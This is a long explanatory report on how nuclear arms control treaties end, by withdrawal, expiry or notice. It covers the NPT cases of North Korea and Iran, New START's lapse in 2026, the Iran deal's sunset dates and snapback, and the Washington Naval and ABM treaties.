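North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal while the treaty still had a fixed term. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their measurements, and they later asked to see two undeclared sites. On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced its withdrawal, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the inspectors' alleged bias. The treaty's three depositaries questioned whether these reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter.

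After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors and supply fuel oil. That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

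Article X does not provide for pausing a notice of withdrawal. On a stricter reading, North Korea had abandoned its first withdrawal and had to give the other parties three more months' notice and a new explanation, so it could not leave before 10 April 2003. A broader objection is that a state should not be able to escape responsibility for its violations by leaving. If that objection makes the notice void, North Korea is still a party. Otherwise, its withdrawal had taken effect by April 2003 even on the stricter reading.

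The other parties have never settled whether North Korea still belongs to the treaty. At a preparatory meeting in 2003, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate so that delegates would not have to decide. DW notes that some UN documents still describe its status as uncertain. The UN's total of 191 parties includes North Korea. That total consists of all 193 UN members except India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan, plus the Holy See and Palestine.

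North Korea's withdrawal had few immediate consequences. The Security Council discussed it in April 2003 but took no action. The Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. North Korea refused and had carried out five more tests by 2017. The required notice gave the Council time to respond, but its members still had to agree on a response.

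The 1995 decision did not change the withdrawal clause, which North Korea invoked both before and after the treaty became permanent. One case cannot show whether an end date would have restrained North Korea. But its first notice of withdrawal led to direct talks with the United States and a promise of two reactors, so the extension vote was never the treaty's only source of leverage. Threatening to leave works best for a country that might actually build a bomb, and such a country will normally use the threat for its own purposes. A renewal vote also gave leverage to countries that had no wish to leave.

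### Iran's threat to leave

Iran had threatened to withdraw but had not given notice by mid-November 2026. After the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, it suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency but insisted it remained committed to the treaty, according to The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025). In September 2025, after UN sanctions had returned, a parliamentary spokesman said lawmakers had settled on a draft exit law. Ghana News Agency's *Iran takes first steps to exit Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2025) reports that the draft was not yet on parliament's agenda. Iranian media reported another urgent bill in March 2026, but the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* notes that parliament had not met in person since the new attacks began.

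The threats became more frequent in the autumn. Diao and Shadati (2026) report for China's Xinhua that the International Atomic Energy Agency voted on 9 September to refer Iran's alleged violations to the Security Council. Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, suggested Iran could leave the treaty if hostilities resumed. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of possible withdrawal an "unavoidable necessity".

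Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026) explains that the security council, not the assembly, would decide whether to withdraw, and the supreme leader would have the final say. Rezaei had said a week earlier that Iran had not decided whether to change its nuclear doctrine. Rahman Ghahremanpour, an analyst in Tehran, told DW that there were serious legal and political obstacles and no full consensus within Iran.

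Iran could make a better case under the withdrawal clause than North Korea did, since military attacks on inspected nuclear facilities are plainly related to the treaty's subject. Its opponents would answer that Iran had already broken its inspection agreement. They might also treat a withdrawal notice as a sign that Iran intended to build a bomb, and attack again during the three months before the withdrawal took effect. This may be why Iran has long threatened to leave but has not done so.

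### The nuclear ban treaty

Countries frustrated with the NPT's slow progress on disarmament also sought to ban nuclear weapons through a separate treaty. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 2021. Mexico told the 2026 conference that 74 states had joined. Rauf gives 99, which apparently includes states that have signed but not ratified.

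The non-nuclear states made the ban treaty partly because they could no longer use the NPT's survival to extract disarmament, and the new treaty did not require the nuclear powers' consent. A movement focused on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons also helped to produce it, and might have done so even if the NPT had kept its fixed term. South Africa, which did much to make the NPT permanent without a vote, has taken a leading part in the ban treaty, which is meant to make up for the NPT's weakness on disarmament. It presents the ban treaty as a complement to the NPT and a legal path towards what Article VI requires. According to the South African Government, its ambassador, Xolisa Mabhongo, was chosen to preside over the ban treaty's first review conference, due to begin in New York in November 2026.

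The ban treaty binds only states that join, so it gives its members little direct influence over the nuclear powers. Its supporters hope that it will make nuclear weapons less acceptable. The nuclear powers have taken it seriously enough to oppose it, and Rauf writes that France has pressed other governments to stay away from it. So far, no nuclear power appears to have given up a warhead because of the ban.

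### If there had been a vote in 2020

If the NPT had been extended in 25-year rolling periods, the parties would have had to decide again at the conference planned for 2020, which met in 2022. Du Preez suspects they could not have agreed on a further period. But that conference failed because Russia objected to a document that needed consensus. Renewal would have needed only a majority, so Russia could not have blocked it alone.

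Low attendance might have been a greater danger under positive renewal. Diplomats from 130 states took part in the 2026 conference. If only 130 states had attended a renewal vote, the required 96 votes would have been 74 percent of those present, and 35 abstentions could have ended the treaty. Governments would presumably have made more effort to attend if the treaty's survival had been at stake, as they did in 1995.

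The 122 governments that voted for the nuclear ban in 2017 would have been more than enough to refuse a renewal of the NPT, or to stop an automatic one. They might have used those votes to demand a timetable for disarmament. But they had described the NPT as essential, so the nuclear powers could have doubted that they would end it. Governments would also have been unable to grant some demands. An American president, for example, could have promised to seek ratification of the test ban, but could not have promised the Senate's consent.

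The length of the periods would also have mattered. An internal South African memorandum of February 1995, which du Preez describes, suggested 15-year periods. The first vote would have come in 2010, when the United States and Russia had just signed New START and the parties managed to agree on an action plan. The second would have come in 2025, the year of the first attacks on Iran. Non-nuclear states might have gained something useful in 2010 and then faced a dangerous vote in 2025. In the years before each vote, governments that doubted the treaty would survive could have begun the lawful preparations that American officials had warned Italy about in 1967.

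## Agreements that ran out on a set date: New START and the Iran nuclear deal

If the NPT's parties had chosen fixed periods in 1995, they would have had to act before each deadline or accept the default outcome. Governments have since faced such deadlines under two other agreements. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had several end dates, and as one of them approached, three European governments restored UN sanctions.

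### How Washington and Moscow bridged earlier gaps

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, had set end dates on their nuclear limits since 1972, and replacements were usually late. That year's Interim Agreement, part of the SALT I accords, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years while negotiators worked on a more comprehensive agreement. They were still negotiating when it expired on 3 October 1977. Shortly before, each government declared it would do nothing inconsistent with the old limits if the other showed the same restraint.

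The fuller agreement, SALT II, was signed in 1979 and was meant to run to the end of 1985. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the US Senate never voted on the treaty, so it never entered into force. Both governments said they would broadly respect it. President Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against SALT II, kept to its main limits for almost a year after its planned end date. The United States exceeded one of them in November 1986, when it armed another bomber with cruise missiles.

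START I took effect in December 1994 and, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, expired on 5 December 2009. The day before, Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised to keep working together in the spirit of the treaty. New START entered into force 14 months after START I expired. The 2002 Moscow Treaty was in force during the gap, but its warhead ceiling applied only at the end of 2012, and inspectors had lost the access that START I gave them.

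*The Aftermath*, a Federation of American Scientists analysis of New START's expiry, describes 2026 as the first time since 1972 without a treaty cap on long-range nuclear weapons. Strictly speaking, no treaty in force capped those weapons between October 1977 and December 1994, but for the first nine of those years the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other they would show restraint. The United States made no such declaration when New START expired.

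### What New START required

Article II of the *New START Treaty* set three ceilings for each country:

- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads on them;
- 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

The third ceiling kept either side from building a large reserve of launchers for a sudden expansion. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States.

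The parties had seven years to reach these levels, and both met the deadline of 5 February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). The ceilings therefore applied for only the last three years of the original ten-year term, or eight years out of fifteen with the extension.

Article XIV of New START gave the treaty a term of ten years unless a new agreement replaced it sooner. If either party raised the question of extension, they had to consider it jointly, and they could agree to extend the treaty "for a period of no more than five years". The article does not say they could do this only once, but *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and the Russian news agency TASS both read it that way. START I supports this reading because it expressly allowed further five-year extensions after the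 first, and New START omits that sentence.

The two governments could have agreed to a longer extension, but it would have required a treaty amendment and, in the United States, probably a two-thirds vote in the Senate. After 2021, the only quick way to keep the limits was an informal promise.

### The extension of 2021

The first deadline was 5 February 2021. According to the Federation of American Scientists, President Donald Trump's administration held few serious talks with Russia for most of his first term. The administration also wanted China to join the negotiations, but China refused. In late 2020 it offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia rejected those terms.

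President Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021 and agreed to the full five-year extension without conditions. The two governments completed it on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. Relations were already very bad, but both governments kept the treaty separate from their other disputes. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that Secretary of State Antony Blinken had demanded the release of opposition leader Alexei Navalny that same week, after a Russian court imprisoned him.

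New START may have lasted its final five years partly because of a few weeks' delay in Moscow a decade earlier. The treaty's term ran from the day the parties exchanged their ratification documents, and the Russian parliament finished its approval only in late January 2011. If both sides had ratified a month earlier, the treaty would have been due to expire while Trump was still president. He might have extended it anyway as the date approached, but he had so far insisted on conditions that Russia would not accept.

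### Suspension without withdrawal

Inspections stopped first, in 2020, when the parties agreed to pause them because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and they never resumed. When the United States wanted to restart them, Russia notified it in August 2022 that Russian sites were temporarily exempt. Washington had already broken off talks about a successor treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In 2021 the Biden administration had proposed covering all Russian nuclear weapons, while Russia also wanted to discuss missile defence, space and non-nuclear weapons.

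On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that he would return to the treaty only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and Britain and France joined arms control talks. Russia stopped its data exchanges and notifications but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension "legally invalid", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), and withheld its own information in response.

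New START had a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause. If Russia had withdrawn, the treaty would have ended for both countries three months later, and the United States could have started adding warheads. Russia instead suspended its participation, which let it stop the inspections and reporting while American forces remained under the ceilings. The United States could have withdrawn, or argued that Russia's breach entitled it to end the treaty, but it preferred to keep the limits even without inspections.

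It is slightly uncertain whether Russia stayed within New START's limits. In its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, on 540 missiles and bombers. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) quotes the State Department's later assessment that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The department was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. A country one warhead below the limit can exceed it by adding warheads to a single missile, so a small excess is weak evidence that Russia was preparing to break out of the treaty.

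### The offer and the expiry

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's central limits for a year after it ended. The offer did not include inspections. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but his government did not reply. In January 2026 he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires."

Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the Russian foreign ministry was still waiting for a formal answer on 4 February. American and Russian representatives meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed keeping the limits informally for six months. Russia's presidential spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed this, but American officials did not. The treaty expired on 5 February. Later that day, Trump wrote that American nuclear experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending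 the old one. He did not say which countries it would include.

Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. He thought the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them. The Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026) reports that the American assistant secretary of state Christopher Yeaw, asked whether there was such an agreement, said he knew of none and that the matter was still up to the president. Kristensen and colleagues report that Yeaw also issued a statement after the expiry, rejecting the offer Putin had made more than four months earlier and calling New START a bad deal.

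### Why neither government saved the treaty

The main American argument was about China. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said in Geneva on 6 February that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that China's arsenal had grown from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 and could exceed 1,000 by 2030. RFE/RL's *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms As Treaty With Russia Expires* (2026) summarises his conclusion that future arms control must be multilateral.

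The size of China's arsenal does not obviously support the case for letting the limits expire. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, with perhaps 34 at most deployed. If China had joined New START on the same terms, it could have deployed its entire arsenal and remained more than 900 warheads below the limit. China also refused to join, and its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, repeated in Geneva that the United States and Russia had to make cuts first.

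A better version of the American argument is that the United States now has to deter two rivals at once. Negotiators set the treaty's ceilings with one nuclear peer in mind, and a larger Chinese force gives American planners more targets. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told CFR that he favoured a modest increase in deployed warheads for this reason. Pranay Vaddi, a Biden adviser, had also said in June 2024 that the United States might need more deployed weapons in the coming years.

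This argument does not explain why Washington ignored an offer that lasted only a year. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators that the United States would be worse off if it had to respond to China's build-up and a rapid Russian expansion at the same time. Thomas Countryman, a former State Department official, welcomed talks with China but feared that making them a precondition would become an excuse for doing nothing with Russia. Trump had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without China.

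Washington's other complaint was that Russia had already abandoned the treaty. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026), which defends Trump's decision, quotes Rubio's argument that the United States could only have bound itself unilaterally. Thomas Wright, a former strategy official in Biden's White House, called New START after 2023 a "zombie extension" and thought the United States should not have kept to it without inspections. DiNanno added that the treaty did not address Russia's large advantage in short-range weapons.

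The complaint about verification is strong, since Putin was offering to continue limits that Russia no longer let anyone inspect. But the limits were not quite unilateral. American intelligence could see that Russia had made no large increase, and the United States could have withdrawn its own promise at any time if that changed.

Russia blamed the American attitude. It had justified the suspension by accusing the West of seeking its "strategic defeat" in Ukraine, and on 3 February 2026 its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that nuclear talks required far-reaching changes in overall American policy towards Russia. The two governments had extended the treaty in 2021 despite their other disputes, but Russia now wanted concessions on those disputes before it would negotiate a successor. It was still willing to offer a temporary freeze. Russia gave up little by making this offer,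 since the freeze involved no inspections and would have kept the United States from adding warheads too.

### What suspension had already ended

Much of what commentators attribute to the expiry had happened years earlier.

| Part of New START | When it stopped |
|---|---|
| Inspections, 18 a year before the pandemic | 2020 |
| Russian figures for deployed forces | After September 2022 |
| Notifications, missile test data and regular consultations | 2023 |
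| Legal ceilings on warheads, missiles and bombers | 5 February 2026 |
| Promise not to interfere with satellites and other monitoring | 5 February 2026 |

Kristensen and Korda write that the expiry removed treaty declarations as a public source of data. The suspension had already cut off this data for Russian forces, so for them the 2026 expiry removed only the prospect of getting it back. Some communication has survived both the suspension and the expiry. *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) reported a Russian diplomat's statement that advance notices of missile tests had stopped too, but CFR wrote in 2026 that the two countries still exchanged standard launch notifications. They do so under a separate 1988 agreement, which has no end date.

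The expiry removed the legal ceilings and the agreed standard by which one government could accuse the other of cheating. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, told CFR that a formal agreement makes deviations matter. The loss of the promise not to interfere with satellites may prove as important. CFR warns that if an early-warning satellite now stops working, analysts could suspect that an attack has begun.

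### Ten months without limits

Neither Russia nor the United States appears to have greatly increased its deployed warheads by December 2026, though the public evidence is thin. Kristensen and colleagues estimated in March that Russia had about 1,796 long-range warheads deployed. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) gives about 1,670 for the United States in February, plus 100 bombs in Europe that New START never covered. Both totals are above the treaty's limit of 1,550 because they include bombs and cruise missiles stored at bomber bases, while the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.

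The estimates for warheads on missiles alone are about 1,370 for the United States and about 1,596 for Russia. The Russian estimate is slightly over the ceiling even before counting bombers, but Kristensen and colleagues judge that Russia still appears to be under it. Outsiders cannot settle a difference of a few dozen warheads without official data or inspections.

The United States and Russia could expand their deployed arsenals much faster than they could build new missiles, because both have warheads in storage and room for them on existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months and up to 400 to its land-based missiles over several years. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Either country could load its bombers within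 days or weeks. If both did everything possible, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the federation thinks this is highly unlikely.

The clearest American preparation for the treaty's expiry concerned submarines. To comply with New START, the US Navy had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class boats. In July 2025, before Putin made his offer, Congress provided $62 million to reopen tubes after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty was due to expire. That would make up to 56 more tubes available. In October 2026 Howard, an American naval officer, still counted 20 working tubes per boat in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (2026), so the work had apparently not got far.

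Diplomats have achieved very little. The two militaries resumed high-level contacts in February (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). In late September, Peskov said that negotiations on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

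On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said their statement contained no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said China had asked him to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping its build-up, which he called "a hard thing" to do. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) pointed to one possible opening, since Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, was unimpressed, and wrote in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China.

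Lavrov's conditional moratorium resembles the declarations of 1977, but only Russia has made one. Putin's offer covered one year, and Russia is due to reconsider its restraint in 2027.

### The Iran deal's staggered end dates

New START's limits all ended on one day, but the negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, spread its end dates over 25 years. The deal was a political agreement between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231.

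Most of the limits concerned enrichment, the process that raises the share of the uranium isotope needed for a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and nuclear weapons use about 90 percent. Enrichment takes place in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. The end dates of the UN's measures were counted from October 2015, and the main nuclear limits ran from January 2016.

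| Planned date | What would end |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN embargo on conventional arms |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on Iran's ballistic missile programme |
| October 2025 | Resolution 2231, including the power to restore UN sanctions quickly |
| January 2026 | Cap of 5,060 older centrifuges enriching uranium |
| January 2031 | Enrichment cap of 3.67 percent, stockpile cap of 300 kg, ban on enrichment at the underground Fordow site |
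| January 2036 | Monitoring of the production of key centrifuge parts |
| January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |

Some of Iran's commitments had no end date. The country pledged never to seek nuclear weapons and remained bound by the NPT. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and to seek ratification of the protocol by 2023.

The order of the dates gave both sides something at each stage. UN restrictions on Iran would gradually end if it complied, and the other powers would keep the limits on its uranium for five years after the centrifuge cap ended. Inspectors would stay longest where ore and machines were produced, because a secret programme would need both. But the order also left a gap in enforcement, because the special procedure for punishing a breach would end in October 2025, while the most important limits would apply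 until January 2031.

### The argument over the "sunsets"

Opponents of the deal called these end dates sunset clauses and argued that they gave Iran a lawful route to the bomb. They said Iran only had to wait, keep its scientists at work within the rules and then install as many modern centrifuges as it liked. American officials had made much the same argument against Italy's proposal for a five-year NPT in 1967. Obama partly conceded the point in an April 2015 interview, saying that by years 13 to 15 the time Iran needed to produce material for a bomb could shrink almost to zero.

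His government defended the deal by comparing it with the alternatives. It estimated that without limits Iran needed two or three months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, and that the deal would lengthen this to about a year for at least a decade. It argued that Iran would not permanently accept stricter rules than other non-nuclear-weapon states, which may enrich uranium under inspection. Under the text, Iran would eventually be treated like them. The government also argued that a president who distrusted Iran in 2031 could still use sanctions and military force, and would know far more about its programme after 15 years of inspections.

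This defence is convincing if the realistic choice in 2015 was between temporary limits and none, but weaker if further sanctions could have produced permanent limits. Nobody can know whether they would have, but when the United States applied more pressure after 2018, Iran did not agree to permanent limits.

In January 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Iran nuclear deal unless the Europeans helped fix it. His demands included making the nuclear limits permanent. American and European diplomats made progress on missiles and inspections that spring but could not agree on the end dates. On 8 May Trump withdrew, calling the sunset provisions "totally unacceptable". The deal had no withdrawal clause, so he did not have to give notice or claim an emergency.

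The end dates were probably Trump's best argument for leaving the deal, but he would probably have left even if the limits had been permanent. He had attacked the deal throughout his election campaign, and he objected to Iran's missiles, its support for armed groups and the money that sanctions relief had released. The withdrawal also brought forward the problem he complained of. The stockpile cap was to last until 2031, but Iran exceeded it in July 2019. By April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, and by June 2025 it had more than 400 kg enriched to that level.

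### Restoring sanctions before the deadline

Resolution 2231 contained an unusual procedure known as snapback. Any of the deal's participants could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, or the old UN sanctions would return. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but a veto could not stop the old ones from returning, because it could only block the resolution that kept them off.

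The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, after the Council refused to extend the expiring arms embargo. Most Council members replied that the United States had lost the right to do so when it left the deal. Britain, France and Germany still had that right but did not use it for years, even as Iran broke one limit after another. They wanted to preserve the chance of a new agreement and could still act later.

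Britain, France and Germany's power to restore UN sanctions on Iran would lapse on 18 October 2025, after which the sanctions would be much harder to restore. The sanctions would return 30 days after notice, so the three countries had to give it by about 18 September. Russia would also take over the Security Council's presidency in October. In July and August the three countries offered to postpone the deadline by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, which had bombed its nuclear sites in June. They gave notice on 28 August. The Council rejected a resolution to continue the sanctions relief on 19 September, and a week later it rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for six more months by four votes to nine, with two abstentions. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

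Iran, Russia and China called the procedure invalid and declared on 18 October that Resolution 2231 had ended on schedule. The deal's former partners therefore disagree about whether UN sanctions are in force. Iran and the United States held indirect talks in February 2026, but a second round of American and Israeli attacks followed. By November, Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, described a "frozen war" of rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz.

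### Who has to act before the date

The 2025 deadline forced Britain, France and Germany to either carry out their threat of sanctions or lose it. They had put up with Iranian breaches since 2019, and without an end date they could have kept threatening sanctions indefinitely. The deadline also gave Iran a reason to stall, since every week without a European notice brought it closer to the day when Russia and China could protect it with their vetoes.

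New START's deadline led to a decision in 2021 but almost none in 2026. A government has to decide before a deadline only if it dislikes what will happen otherwise. Biden wanted to keep the treaty's limits, so he had to act within two weeks. Trump did not mind losing them, and he could let them lapse without refusing Putin's offer, explaining himself to Congress or even settling the disagreements within his own government.

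Whether a treaty ends or continues by default can matter a lot when governments are undecided. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two governments each have a 60 percent chance of wanting to continue a treaty, a 20 percent chance of wanting to end it and a 20 percent chance of reaching no decision, and that neither influences the other. If both must agree to continue, the treaty has a 36 percent chance of surviving (0.6 × 0.6). If it continues until one of them gives notice, the same preferences give it a 64 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8).

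New START might still have ended even if it had been written to last until a party withdrew. To end it, Trump would have had to announce a withdrawal and invoke the supreme interests clause, as he did with the INF Treaty in 2019.

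## Agreements ended by one party's notice: the Washington Naval, ABM and INF treaties

The Washington Naval, ABM and INF treaties ended because one party gave notice, whereas New START expired without any government having to do so. Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, and the United States gave notice under the ABM Treaty in 2001 and the INF Treaty in 2019. Each country had to wait before the limits stopped applying to it, and the United States also had to name the extraordinary events that had endangered its supreme interests.

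### One notice for five navies

The Washington treaty of 1922 fixed the relative size of five fleets. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships (mainly battleships), Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. According to Roger Dingman's history for the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan accepted the 5:5:3 ratio in return for limits on fortifying island bases in the Pacific. Many Japanese officers still resented the ratio, including Admiral Kanji Kato, who swore that "war with America starts today" and wanted a fleet at least 70 percent as strong as the American one.

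Article XXIII of the Washington Naval Treaty (text on ibiblio) kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. If a party gave notice at least two years before that date, the treaty would end then. Otherwise it would continue until two years after a party gave notice. Either way, it would end for all parties, and they had to meet in conference within a year of the notice. A party that wanted to leave sooner had few options. It could call a conference if changed circumstances affected its naval security, but the others had to agree to any amendment. It could also suspend most of its obligations during a war that affected its naval defence.

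Japan's notice ended the Washington Naval Treaty for every party because the limits made sense only in relation to each other. If the treaty had survived Japan's departure, the United States and Britain would have been held to 525,000 tons each while Japan built without limit, and each would have had to give its own notice and wait two years to leave. The drawback was that governments that still wanted limits could not continue the treaty without Japan and had to negotiate a new one.

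The Japanese ambassador in Washington, Hiroshi Saito, delivered the notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. (Finke mistakenly places the notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty was not yet 13 years old.) *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935) reprints the formal notice, in which Saito cited Article XXIII and gave no reason, since the article did not require one. He explained Japan's position in a separate note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed.

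The American response was restrained. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Secretary of State Cordell Hull expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty (Hull, 1934). He also pointed out that the limits would apply for two more years, which left time to negotiate. An American telegram published by the U.S. Department of State advised against criticizing Japan for something it had "a legal right to do". The sender thought Japan had acted illegally by violating the Nine-Power Treaty on China.

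### The London talks and the new battleships

The powers met in London in December 1935, within the year that Article XXIII allowed. Japan proposed a "common upper limit", a single ceiling for every navy. Under the old tonnages, the United States and Britain would each have had to scrap 210,000 tons to match Japan, or let Japan build 210,000 tons to match them. In Senate testimony hosted on ibiblio, a witness described this as changing the 5-5-3 ratio to 3-3-3 or 5-5-5.

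The American reply is in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. Norman Davis argued that equal navies would not make countries equally secure, because some had longer coasts, more distant possessions or more scattered duties than others. A well-placed country with an equal fleet would have far more than it needed to defend itself. He offered a proportional cut in all fleets, which would have kept the ratio. Japan had offered small adjustments for countries' different needs, but only within a common ceiling. Its delegates walked out on 15 January 1936.

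The parties held talks during the notice period, as the treaty required, but reached no agreement. Dingman mainly blames the Japanese admirals, but also faults Franklin Roosevelt and Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, for putting little of their own authority behind the conference. British and American leaders thought they would win a race to build warships. Governments had also come to see warship orders as a way to revive their economies, whereas in the 1920s they had wanted to save money by building fewer ships.

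The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936 that limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. *London Naval Treaties* calls it powerless because Japan, Germany and Italy did not accept it. But the signatories had provided for the gun limit to rise to 16 inches if Japan did not accept the lower figure by April 1937. Hansard (1937) records the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, telling Parliament that Japan had declined on 27 March. In the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol signed June 30, 1938*, the three governments used another provision to raise the battleship limit to 45,000 tons. These escalator clauses were an early kind of relaxation condition, triggered by a rival's armament rather than a reduction in danger. They let the three governments match outsiders without ending their own treaty.

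The Washington treaty and a 1930 treaty that had prolonged the ban on new battleships expired on the same day, and Britain laid down two battleships the next morning, 1 January 1937. That November, Japan laid down the *Yamato*, which was to displace about 64,000 tons and carry 18.1-inch guns, far beyond the old limits. Japan had begun planning ships of this class in 1934, according to *London Naval Treaties*. The Washington treaty restricted construction but not design, so Japan could lawfully do the slow preparatory work before and during the notice period.

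The United States had started to rearm before Japan's notice. In 1934 Congress approved more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft, spread over eight years. Much of this was catching up, because the American fleet was still below its treaty limits.

Japan left because of the balance of naval power and did not accuse anyone of breaking the treaty. It had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933, yet the treaty lasted until the earliest date on which notice could end it. That is some evidence that the long minimum term worked, although Japan also had financial reasons for restraint. In 1930 its prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, had warned that Japan could not win an arms race.

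### The ABM Treaty and its "extraordinary events"

The ABM Treaty was based on the idea that two countries are less likely to attack each other, and have less reason to add missiles, if neither can shield itself from retaliation. It banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles but let each country protect two sites, a limit reduced in 1974 to one site with at most 100 interceptors.

Bush announced the American withdrawal on 13 December 2001. The formal notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, went to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. In it, the United States justified the withdrawal by saying that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia were now cooperative. It added that, since 1972, various states and armed groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction, and that several states were developing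 long-range missiles.

These reasons fit the withdrawal clause only loosely. The spread of missiles was related to missile defence, but it had taken nearly 30 years, so it was more of a trend than an event. The attacks of 11 September were extraordinary, but the attackers used airliners, which missile defences are not built to stop. Bush connected the two by arguing that terrorists also wanted missiles. Whether this argument was convincing made little legal difference, because the treaty had no mechanism for evaluating a party's decision, as the American Society of International Law's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* notes.

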